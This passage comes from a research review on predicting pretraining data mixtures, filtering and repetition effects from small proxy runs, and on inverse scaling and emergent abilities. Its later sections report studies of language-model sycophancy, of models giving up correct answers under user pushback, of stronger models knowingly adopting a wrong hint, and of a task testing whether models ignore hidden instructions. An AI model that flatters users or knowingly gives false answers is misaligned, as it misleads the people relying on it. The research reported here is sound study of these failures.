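The researchers applied the law to midtraining, using mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. They fitted it on models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active) and used it to choose a mixture for one with 55 billion (1.2 billion active). As model size grew, the best mixture had a larger share of knowledge data and smaller shares of mathematics and code. On a weighted average of seven benchmarks, the large model scored 53.2 with the chosen mixture and 51.4 with one that an earlier method had tuned on small models. It scored 49.6 with a mixture designed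 by people, even though they had picked it by testing many recipes on the large model itself.

This result gives some support to both views. Accounting for model size added 1.8 points, but the mixture copied from a small model also beat the human choice by 1.8 points. The result also doesn't establish a reversal, because the copied mixture came from a different search method and might have lost at small scale too.

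### Quality, repetition and model size in one formula

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, a study from ByteDance, combined the two explanations. They sorted web text into six bands by quality and estimated how much information a model gains from each band during training:

information = f × U × log(K) × (1 − e^(−λR / log(K)))

In this formula, f is the information density of the band, U is the number of different tokens used from it, R is how many times training repeats them, and K is the total number of training tokens. The fitted density falls by about 60% from each band to the next. The value of λ rises with model size, so a larger model gains more from the first few passes and less from later ones. A large model therefore exhausts the value of good text sooner than a small one, even when both train on the same number of tokens.

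A power law predicts the loss from the sum of the bands. The team fitted the formula to 27 training runs, which covered three mixtures and nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They then used it to predict the loss of new mixtures and larger models, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. Ranking mixtures is harder because their losses are similar. On 25 new mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76.

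Searching 100,000 random mixtures with the formula gave the following best choices for a source of 500 billion tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Best 5% of text | Next 15% | Next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 1.2 billion | 1 trillion | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 300 billion | 55% | 44% | under 1% |
| 7 billion | 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% |

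The best mixture includes more varied text when the model is larger or the run is longer. However, even the mixture in the last row is heavily filtered, with almost nothing from the lower 60% of the source and the best 5% repeated about 16 times. The trend across sizes is also calculated. Liu and colleagues trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on the mixture their search recommended, which gave a lower loss than their preset mixtures. That supports the formula at one size but doesn't test how the best mixture changes with size.

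### A filter that loosens as compute grows

If the best filter also loosens when no text repeats, repetition can't be the whole explanation. The strongest evidence that it does comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the Apple study mentioned earlier.

Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking, selects documents that resemble benchmark questions:

1. Take the training questions from ten benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
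2. For each question, rank the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it.
3. Train a small, fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample, and use it to score the whole collection.

The scores allow a filter to be as strict or loose as needed. The Apple researchers compared the top 3%, the top 10%, the top 30% and the whole of Nemotron-CC, a web collection of 6.3 trillion tokens. For each version, they trained 53 models of 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters on up to 152 billion tokens each, then fitted curves that predict average benchmark accuracy from model size and number of training tokens. Even the top 3% contains about 190 billion tokens, so no run had to repeat data.

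The top 3% gave the best results up to about 10^21 FLOP, and the top 10% became the best choice around 10^22. The fitted rule for the best percentage to keep is 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25, where C is training compute in FLOP. It gives 4% at 10^20 FLOP, 13% at 10^22 and 22% at 10^23. At 10^23, the top 30% is the best of the four tested options. The largest of these runs used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the move from 3% to 10% is mostly within the range tested, but the move to 30% is a forecast for about 17 times more compute.

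On a second collection, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the filter loosened more slowly, with an exponent of 0.14 instead of 0.25, and the best choice at 10^23 FLOP was still the top 10%. If both rules held, the best filter would keep everything at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the first collection but only at around 10^30 for the second. The researchers don't extend their rules that far, and they note that a different curve might fit better as the percentage approaches 100.

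The Apple study also separates model size from training length. When the model was fixed at 6.6 billion parameters and only the number of tokens grew, the exponent dropped to 0.13, and the best filter did not reach 30% at any compute budget below 10^24 FLOP. Much of the loosening therefore seems to come from larger models, which fits the capacity explanation.

Filtering kept its advantage even though the best strictness changed. On the benchmarks it targeted, the method needed 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute than rival filters to reach the same accuracy, and 4.7 times less than no filtering. It beat those filters at every scale tested. The researchers also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens, keeping the top 10% of the data each time.

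| Collection | Lead over no filter, 140 billion tokens | Lead over no filter, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |
| Nemotron-CC | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |

The lead halves with ten times as many tokens. Repetition doesn't explain this on DCLM-RefinedWeb, where the top 10% holds about 2.4 trillion tokens. But the lead could shrink without reversing, since accuracy on these benchmarks may be levelling off.

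The choice of benchmark mattered more than scale. On 39 benchmarks that the filter had not targeted, the model trained for 1.4 trillion tokens on filtered DCLM-RefinedWeb scored 44.2, the same as the model trained on unfiltered text. A model trained on text from an older filter scored 46.3, though it had done worse on the targeted benchmarks.

### The case for no filter at all

Mohri and colleagues take the view to its limit by asking which dataset gives the lowest loss when a developer can train a model of any size for as long as it keeps improving. This scenario represents a future in which compute is plentiful and new text is scarce.

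The main experiment compared unfiltered Common Crawl text with the five filtered versions described in the first section, using loss on three cleaner collections: ordinary English web pages, educational pages and synthetic textbooks. The unfiltered text gave the highest loss of the six datasets when compute was low, but the lowest at the largest compute budget. There, a model with 1 billion parameters reached a loss of 3.37, and loss was still falling as models grew. Larger models also needed fewer training tokens before the unfiltered text overtook the filtered versions.

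The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, far too few for a billion-parameter model. To check whether this shortage explained the result, the researchers repeated the test with 100 million tokens from that filter, and the unfiltered text still worked better once the model was large enough. Results on three simple benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

They also added two kinds of junk to the unfiltered text: random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, and extra web pages with their words shuffled. In a model with 15 million parameters, both kinds raised the loss. At 330 million parameters, the random strings did much less damage, and the shuffled pages helped. After about 11 billion training tokens, every dataset with shuffled pages had overtaken the original except the largest, which had eight times as much junk as normal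 text. The researchers expect that one to overtake it too with more training.

Shuffled pages can help because they keep some information. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. A large enough model can apparently learn from this without learning to write scrambled sentences, because a few words are enough to distinguish a shuffled page from an ordinary one. The first word alone is not enough, and the advantage of the shuffled data disappeared at that position.

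This explanation also suggests which bad data remains harmful at any model size. If many normal-looking pages say that the capital of France is Copenhagen, a larger model will learn the mistake. To look for such errors, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model classify them. Pages that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This result is reassuring about factual errors, but it doesn't address dangerous knowledge, which is often accurate.

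### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

A sample of 670 million tokens is a tiny part of the 240-trillion-token collection it came from, so the researchers repeated the comparison with larger samples. They used a single filter, RefinedWeb, which keeps 13% of the text, and asked how long a model must train on unfiltered text to beat its best possible result on the filtered text.

| Sample size | Passes needed by a 1-billion-parameter model | Training tokens |
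|---|---|---|
| 670 million | about 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | about 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | about 10 | 100 billion |

A sample 15 times as large needs about 150 times as much training before unfiltered text overtakes filtered text. With a large enough sample, small models never reach this crossover. At 80 million parameters, unfiltered text won on the smallest sample, but the researchers predict no crossover on the largest. Bigger models needed far fewer passes over the data to reach it. Some of the crossovers are estimates, because the runs ended too early and the researchers extended the loss curves.

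Mohri and colleagues then used two methods to estimate the compute at which the whole collection would beat its filtered version. One fixes training tokens at 600 per parameter, and the other fixes passes over the collection at four. Both give about 10^30 FLOP, and the researchers treat this agreement as a sign that the forecast is robust. But at that compute, the two methods imply very different training runs. The first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes, and the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and four passes.

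Their best available estimate for frontier pretraining, from a 2025 source, was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The forecast requires 2,000 times as much. Even if the largest runs have grown several-fold since then, it would still require hundreds of times more compute. They also cite a 2025 forecast of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, which would be a tenth of the compute required.

The forecast extends from 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion, a factor of 24,000, and several things could change along the way. Larger samples of the web contain more duplicates. Developers who run short of good text can generate more with other models, which would at least delay the crossover. All the models in the study were dense, so they used every parameter for every token, and none went through post-training. RefinedWeb is also only one filter, so even if unfiltered text beats it, a looser filter might do better than both.

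### Observed reversals and forecasts

These results differ in how directly they support the view. Some are measured reversals, while others are gradual shifts in the best setting or predictions from a fitted curve.

| Result | What grew | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues: unfiltered image-caption pairs overtake a 10% filter | Training length | Observed sign change |
| Mohri and colleagues: unfiltered web text overtakes five filters | Model size and training length | Observed sign change |
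| Kang and colleagues: two tuned mixtures change places | Training length | Observed sign change, but tiny |
| Apple study: best filter moves from 3% to 10% | Model size and training length | Optimum shift, mostly within the data |
| Apple study: best filter reaches 30% | Model size and training length | Forecast |
| Li and colleagues: more knowledge data in larger models | Model size | Optimum shift calculated from a formula |
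| Liu and colleagues: more varied text in larger models and longer runs | Model size and training length | Optimum shift calculated from a formula |
| Mohri and colleagues: the whole crawl wins at 10^30 FLOP | Model size, training length and amount of data | Forecast |

Whether a result counts as a reversal depends partly on the question. The decision whether to use Apple's filter came out the same at every scale tested, but the better choice between keeping 3% and 10% of the data changed between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. Small runs are therefore safer for choosing a filtering method than for deciding how much data it should keep.

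The direction of the shift is fairly consistent. The K2 Team's fitted curves also favoured web-heavy data in the largest model, although *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found no clear trend in the best filter. The studies agree much less on the speed of the shift. Even within the Apple study, changing the web collection nearly halved the exponent, so a developer would have to measure the trend on the actual data rather than take it from a published formula.

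Repeated data, rather than scale, may also explain both large sign changes. Both tests filtered a fixed pool of data, which left fewer examples, so the same amount of training repeated each one more often than without filtering. Filtered examples were repeated about ten times as often in the image-caption test, and in the web-text test from about twice as often with the loosest filter to almost fifty times as often with the strictest. In the Apple experiments that avoided repetition, the best filter still became looser with scale, but unfiltered text never performed best.

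## The view that many reversals come from how the experiment is set up

Small and large runs usually differ in more than size. A large run repeats scarce data more often, and engineers tune its settings more carefully. Some researchers think that many reversals come from these other differences, and that small runs would predict the results of large runs much better without them. That would help developers, who can correct a faulty experimental design with little compute but can see an effect of size only by training larger models.

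Most of the evidence concerns the repetition rate, which is the number of times a run goes through a dataset, and the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the model's parameters.

### How a shorter run changes the repetition rate

Developers often mix a small amount of excellent text with a nearly unlimited supply of web text. The repetition rate of the small source follows from three numbers:

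repetition rate = training tokens × share of the mixture / tokens in the source

For example, suppose a source holds 117 million tokens and makes up 10% of a run of 10 billion tokens. The run draws a billion tokens from it, which is about 8.5 passes. A test run one sixteenth as long draws only 62.5 million tokens, which is about half a pass. But if the developer also cuts the source to a sixteenth of its size, the test run makes about 8.5 passes, as the full run does.

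| Run | Source | Passes at a 10% share | Passes at a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 117 million tokens | 8.5 | 43 |
| 625 million tokens | 117 million tokens | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 625 million tokens | 7.3 million tokens | 8.5 | 43 |

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues measured how quickly repeated text loses its value, and Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, summarise their findings. When a run repeats its whole dataset, up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text, worthwhile gains continue until about 16, and they end at about 40. The decline follows a formula for how many passes' worth of new text the repeated text replaces:

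effective passes = 1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))

Here r is the repetition rate, and researchers fit k to their results. If k is 15, 4 passes are worth 3.7, 16 are worth 10.5 and 40 are worth 14.9, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

If the short run draws on the whole source, even a 50% share means fewer than three passes, so the developer sees almost no penalty for using a lot of this excellent but scarce text. In the full-length run, the same share means 43 passes, most of them nearly worthless. A developer who relies on the short run will therefore choose too large a share.

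### A test of matched repetition

In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the prediction error this causes. They mixed FineWeb, a large web collection, with a small source, either WikiText (117 million tokens of Wikipedia's best articles) or 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. At each of five model sizes, they trained on a series of mixtures, usually 5 percentage points apart, to find the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the small source.

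The target run was about 3.74 billion tokens long. The researchers repeated the search in runs one sixteenth as long, once with the whole source and once with the source shrunk in proportion. The developers of the MiniMax-01 model had already shrunk sources this way to choose data, but they had not isolated the effect of repetition.

| Model size | Best WikiText share, short run, whole source | Best share, short run, shrunk source | Best share, full run |
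|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 100% | 20% | 75% |
| 124 million | 100% | 15% | 35% |
| 345 million | 95% | 10% | 20% |
| 757 million | 90% | 10% | 15% |
| 1.17 billion | 100% | 5% | 15% |

For the model with 1.17 billion parameters, the short run with the whole source predicted that training on WikiText alone would work best. At full length, that would mean 32 passes over WikiText. The best share of WikiText was actually 15%, so the prediction was off by 0.85. Shrinking the source for the short run cut the error from 0.85 to 0.10 for WikiText and from 0.70 to 0.15 for PubMed.

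An error of 0.10 is still large, because the source's best share is 15% and the controlled run recommended only a third of that. All five controlled runs recommended too little. In the smallest model, control raised the prediction error from 0.25 to 0.55. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText at full length, and Zhou and colleagues think the shrunken source contained too little distinct text for it to learn from.

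A developer can also correct the error without shrinking the source, by measuring how the best mixture changes with run length. In the 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best number of WikiText passes was 2.0 at 234 million tokens and 2.8 at 468 million. If each doubling of the run multiplies this number by 1.4, it reaches 7.7 passes at 3.74 billion tokens, or a share of 24%. This estimate differs from the best share by 0.09, about the same error as in the single controlled run.

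The advantage of control is therefore mainly that it uses fewer tokens. A search at one short length uses about 6% of the target's tokens for each mixture tried, while a search at two lengths uses 19%. For the largest model, the uncontrolled trend was more accurate than the controlled one with three or four lengths, but four lengths use 94% of the target's tokens. For the 124-million-parameter model on WikiText, the uncontrolled trend was more accurate with just two lengths, with an error of 0.03 compared with 0.20 for the controlled trend.

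One controlled run also worked less well when the researchers mixed all three sources. For the 757-million-parameter model, the mixture chosen from that run had 15% high-quality text, but the best mixture had 35%. Using 15% instead of 35% raised the loss from 2.77 to 2.85. Adding a second controlled run of a different length was enough to find the best mixture.

These experiments test predictions from shorter runs, not from smaller models, because every prediction was for a model of the same size. The target runs were also short for the larger models. The 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, or about 3 tokens per parameter, while many proxy experiments use 20. The researchers measured loss only on WikiText and PubMed, so the best mixture for general benchmarks could be different.

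### A formula for mixtures with a scarce source

Sedova and colleagues, mostly at Apple, studied the same problem in more than 2,000 training runs, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. Their scarce sources included German, French and Swahili text, mathematics, and the highest-rated web pages. The rest of each mixture was web text that never repeated.

In these mixtures, the best number of passes over the repeated text was as high as 15 to 20, far more than the four that developers often treat as a limit. The fresh web text apparently keeps the model from overfitting, which means memorising the repeated text and getting worse on new text. Overfitting depended on the number of passes, regardless of how the repeated text's share of the mixture, its size and the length of the run combined to produce that number.

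Training larger models on more tokens can make a change in the best share of a data source look like an effect of model size. With 50 million tokens of German text, the best share of German in the training data was 9.5% for a 101-million-parameter model but only 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter one. But the researchers used roughly 100 training tokens per parameter, so the larger model trained on about five times as many tokens. Both shares amount to about 20 passes through the German text. A developer who used the 9.5% share for the larger model would have repeated that text about 100 times.

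The best filter can change for the same reason. In another experiment, the researchers kept different amounts of the highest-rated web text and mixed each selection with unfiltered pages. The top 5% gave the lowest loss in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it at around 5 billion tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, which was repeated far more often. This resembles the loosening of filters in the previous section, but the cause here was repetition.

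The researchers then built repetition into a formula for the loss on the scarce subject. It first adds up how much useful text the model has seen:

effective data = fresh web tokens + τ × source size × effective passes

The factor τ says how much a token from the scarce source is worth compared with a web token. The loss is then

loss = E + C / N^β + B × N^δ / (effective data)^α + γ × h

where N is the number of parameters, h is the scarce source's share, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The second term falls as models grow, because larger models are more capable. The factor N^δ works the other way, making a shortage of data cost more in a larger model. This matches the experiments, in which larger models overfitted sooner but still reached a lower loss before they did.

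At a fixed model size, a version of this formula led to much better data mixtures than one that treated repeated text as new. A developer using the simpler formula would typically waste 88% of the training tokens, meaning that the best mixture would have reached the same loss with 12% as many tokens. With the repetition formula, the typical waste was 26%.

The gain was much smaller when the researchers fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's results. On a score where 1 means perfect prediction, the formula that accounted for repetition scored 0.65 for German, and the one that ignored it scored 0.59. For mathematics, the scores were 0.73 and 0.71. Accounting for repetition evidently improves predictions for longer runs more than predictions for larger models.

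Matching the repetition rate is also only approximate, because the best rate rises with the length of the run. This may be why the controlled short runs of Zhou and colleagues gave too low an estimate of how much of the scarce source to use.

How much repetition harms a model also depends on other training settings. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that up to ten passes over strictly filtered data could beat a single pass over the tenfold larger dataset it came from. This held across several orders of magnitude of compute, but only after they had adapted the training recipe to repeated data. A developer who tests strict filtering with settings designed for unrepeated text may therefore give up on it too early. Mohri and colleagues object that these results don't reach the very high compute at which they expect unfiltered data to win.

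Repetition is especially important in safety experiments because the relevant data is often scarce. Suppose a team has written 100 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems and tests them at a 1% share of the training data. In a run of 10 billion tokens, each story appears once. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, the same share would require 1,000 passes through the stories. To avoid this, the team would have to lower the share or write far more stories, and either change would mean the large run no longer used the intervention tested in the small one. Using a smaller set of stories in the small run, at the same share, would at least show what heavy repetition does.

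### How the learning rate can pick the winner

Researchers usually compare data recipes using the same training settings. Wang and colleagues argue that this can favour one recipe over another, because the best settings depend on the data. Since developers tune the large run to the chosen dataset, a small experiment should predict which dataset gives the best model after tuning. DataDecide doesn't show whether small experiments can do this, because it used the same settings for every recipe.

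To show the problem, they trained models with 125 million parameters on the standard version of DCLM, a filtered web collection, and on a version with a stricter rule for removing pages with many repeated phrases. They tried two similar learning rates, both close to the best. At the lower rate, the standard version had the lower loss and the higher average score on five benchmarks. At the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures.

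The model size was the same throughout, so scale did not cause this reversal. But if a developer had used one rate for the small model and another for the large one, the reversal would have looked like a scale effect.

Experiments with larger models can mislead in the same way. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on six blends of web text that had scored high or low for quality. At a high learning rate of 3 × 10^(−3), a blend with 70% high-scoring text looked best, but after tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than the half-and-half blend's.

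### The argument from a single training step

Wang and colleagues explain the flip with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point from its slope and curvature. For one training step with learning rate η, the loss on the test text changes by roughly

change in loss ≈ −η × a + (η² / 2) × b

The number a measures alignment, meaning how closely the direction the training data pushes the parameters matches the direction that lowers the test loss. The number b measures how sharply the loss curves along the direction the training data pushes. If b is large and positive, a long step overshoots and loses part of the gain.

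Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 40, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 20. A more negative change is better.

| Learning rate | Change with A | Change with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.00098 | −0.00089 | A |
| 0.01 | −0.0080 | −0.0080 | Equal |
| 0.02 | −0.0120 | −0.0140 | B |

Dataset A pushes the model in a better direction, but long steps do more harm when training on it. Halving the learning rate halves the effect of direction and quarters the harm from long steps, so at very small rates only direction matters. The proposed remedy is therefore to train proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller than usual, typically between 10^(−5) and 10^(−6). At much smaller rates, the computer would round some parameter changes to zero.

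What holds for a single step may not hold for a full training run, and a good direction in a small model may not be good in a large one. The researchers therefore ran two more checks. Within one model size, the recipes that did well at a tiny learning rate also tended to do well after full tuning. When small and large models were both trained at tiny learning rates, the recipes ranked in almost the same order at both sizes.

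They also proved that tiny learning rates preserve the ranking of two datasets in random-feature models, which are simple networks where only the last layer learns. The proof requires these networks to be wide enough, and it doesn't cover the language models in the experiments.

Adding up the alignment over the first 2,000 steps of training gives more direct support. Even at higher learning rates, the small model's total alignment predicted the ranking of the tuned large models with a correlation of about 0.88, compared with less than 0.4 for its actual loss. The effects of long steps had apparently hidden the information about which data was better, rather than removed it.

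### The test on 23 recipes

The main test covered 23 recipes: ten mixtures from the Pile (a collection of text from many sources), three well-known web collections, six blends of highly rated and poorly rated text, and four versions of DCLM with stricter limits on repetition. The proxies had 70 million to 125 million parameters, and the two main target models had 774 million and 1 billion. For each recipe, the researchers tuned the target's learning rate, batch size (the amount of text processed per step) and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small). The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

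With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the proxies and the 774-million-parameter target was below 0.75. The correlation rose above 0.92 for all three model families once the proxies' learning rate was small enough. The paper's main result is a correlation above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter proxy and the 1-billion-parameter target. The text gives this proxy's learning rate as 10^(−5), while the caption of the corresponding graph gives 10^(−6). Both are within the recommended range.

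Tiny learning rates also improved the final choice of training data. When a developer could test only a few of the proxy's top-ranked options at full size, standard learning rates sometimes led to a loss more than 0.25 above the best available. With tiny rates, the gap was consistently smaller, and results varied less between random seeds. The ranking also settled early. After about a quarter of the training steps, a 70-million-parameter proxy already had a correlation above 0.95 with the tuned target.

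This is strong evidence that some disagreements between small and large models come from the learning rate, at least up to 1 billion parameters. But a model trained at such a low rate learns very slowly, so it probably won't show abilities that appear only after a lot of learning, such as memorising rare facts. The ranking also depends on how well each dataset matches the test text, so the wrong data will still rank higher if the test text is badly chosen.

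All the runs made a single pass over their data. Wang and colleagues name repeated data as an open problem, because it is hard to shrink a dataset without changing how often training repeats it. Zhou and colleagues tested one possible solution, matched shrinking. Their experiments also suggest that the learning rate matters less in some comparisons than in others, because the best rate for a given run length hardly changed as they varied the share of WikiText or PubMed.

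### Reversals that these controls do not explain

The main reply comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. The best filter became less strict with scale in runs that never repeated data, so repetition can't explain that shift.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* weakens this reply, because its experiments also avoided repetition and found no clear trend. But its filter selected pages that resembled a reference collection rather than benchmark questions, and its models had at most 1.3 billion parameters. A model of that size must train on about 130 billion tokens to reach 10^21 FLOP, which is roughly the compute at which the best filter started to become less strict in the other study. The smaller experiments may therefore have stopped too early to show the shift.

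The learning rate could still explain part of the trend. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the blends with a larger share of well-rated text needed higher learning rates, and so did the stricter version of DCLM. Developers normally lower the learning rate as models grow. If they lower it too far, large models trained on strictly filtered text will lose the most performance, and looser filters will appear to improve with scale. This is only a conjecture, but a developer could test it by tuning the learning rate separately for each filter at two model sizes.

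Model size must be part of the explanation for the crossover that Mohri and colleagues found. They shrank the unfiltered web text and its filtered versions together, keeping their relative sizes the same as in the full collection. For a given number of training tokens, models with 15 million and 330 million parameters repeated each dataset equally often. Yet the unfiltered text overtook all the filtered versions only in the larger models. Repetition may still be part of the cause, because larger models stop gaining from a small dataset sooner.

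Zhou and colleagues' own results show the clearest sign of a size effect. All five models in their full-length runs trained on the same number of tokens from the same sources, so a given share of a source meant the same repetition rate at every model size. The best share of WikiText still fell from 75% in the smallest model to 15% in the largest, and the best share of PubMed fell from 70% to 20%. Most of that change happened among the smallest models. From 345 million parameters upward, the best share moved by no more than 5 percentage points for either source.

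## The view that large models behave in ways small ones cannot show

The small models in those experiments often pointed to the wrong mixture, but they did respond to the data. Some researchers have the more basic worry that the behaviour a developer cares about may be missing from small models, or may move in the opposite direction once models pass a certain size. In that case, matching the repetition rate and learning rate wouldn't help, because the small run would either not show the behaviour or show a trend that reverses at larger sizes.

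Much of the evidence is about how behaviour changes with model size when nobody has deliberately changed the training data, so it is only indirect evidence about the effects of data interventions.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

A larger model predicts its training text more accurately, including the parts that are false. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, reasoned that larger models should therefore repeat popular misconceptions more often, and called this kind of decline in truthfulness inverse scaling. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, answered with a harmless remark about mirrors reflecting light, while the largest, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less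 truthful than one 60 times smaller. Even with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

The scoring partly favours small models, because any reply that asserts nothing false counts as truthful, even if it is useless. While writing about half of the questions, the researchers also discarded any that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which did not allow non-answers, and the decline appeared in model families that the researchers had not used to choose the questions. On similarly worded questions without a misconception, larger models did better.

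In Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues had language models write the test questions, which let them check many behaviours with little effort. One was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. According to the summary in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same trend in Google's PaLM models. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion.

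Post-training also affects which behaviours a model shows. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open checkpoints from five model lineages. Every base model moved its answer towards a claim in the prompt. Abandoning a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. A team that tested its pretraining data only on base models would therefore miss this second kind of sycophancy, whatever the models' size.

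McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more such tasks. It drew 99 submissions, and 11 won prizes. The organisers tested them on models trained with roughly 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that entrants could not use to select their examples. They proposed four causes for the failures.

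| Proposed cause | Example task |
|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the prompt | Copy a sentence exactly, including its typo |
| The model imitates bad patterns in its training data | Conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false" |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Answer a quiz question after someone has added the word "not" |
| Examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | Judge a bet by its odds, after ten examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost |

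In one version of the betting task, David takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and he wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so taking it was a mistake, but many larger models judged the decision by its result. Models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP did no better or worse than guessing. The largest models in DataDecide used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, so a developer testing data at that scale would not have seen the problem.

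### When the trend turns back

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost five times as much as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the trend became flat or U-shaped on the four remaining tasks, where performance had kept falling as the models grew.

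They suggest that a U-shape arises when a task contains an easier "distractor" task with a different answer. On a question with two options, a model that can do neither task guesses, one that can do only the distractor task gets it wrong, and one that can do the real task gets it right. The invented numbers below illustrate the result.

| Model | Can do the distractor | Can do the real task | Accuracy |
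|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% of questions | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Large | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Very large | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Both skills improve steadily with size, but accuracy falls and then recovers. A developer who had only the first three models would expect the fourth to get almost everything wrong.

Performance can also improve with model size and then decline, as it did on a contest task where the model had to ignore instructions hidden in later text. The fits described in earlier sections can predict a crossover because they assume that each recipe's loss keeps falling along the same kind of curve. If a behaviour reverses above the tested range, a trend fitted to several small sizes can have the wrong sign, however precise the measurements are.

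Several of the original failures no longer occur. GPT-4 did well on the betting task in 2023 and almost perfectly on a misleading algebra task, though it still did poorly when asked to end a famous quotation in an unfamiliar way. Researchers have since found other failures. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compared models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and reports that larger ones did worse on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Some of these cases may be chance, since smaller models will happen to do better on a few problems in any large set. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

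*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) gives an example that is especially relevant to safety testing. On hard arithmetic problems with a wrong hint, GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, while stronger models sometimes did. On easier problems, however, GPT-3.5 adopted hints 24% to 32% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some skill to justify a wrong answer, so a weak model can look safe on hard problems only because it lacks that skill. The detailed evidence is thin, consisting of eight failures in which the stronger model typically found the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and gave the hinted answer anyway.

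### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An ability can also appear only in larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and concluded that nobody can predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It gets the whole number right with probability p^5, while the expected number of wrong digits is 5 × (1 − p).

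| Chance of getting one digit right | Exact answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The last column falls in equal steps, but exact answers stay rare for a long time and then become common. The weakest of these models would usually score zero on a 100-question test, although its true accuracy is slightly above zero.

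The researchers found this pattern in GPT-3. Its accuracy on four-digit addition seemed to jump with model size, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. With enough test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a set of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the claims depended on two measures that give either full credit or none. The answer probabilities used in DataDecide avoid this all-or-nothing scoring.

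Later work supports part of this reply. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that even the format of the questions affects how predictable a benchmark looks. When models answered MMLU exam questions with only a letter, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss. Scoring the letter together with the text of the answer raised this to 61%, with almost no change in the best accuracy.

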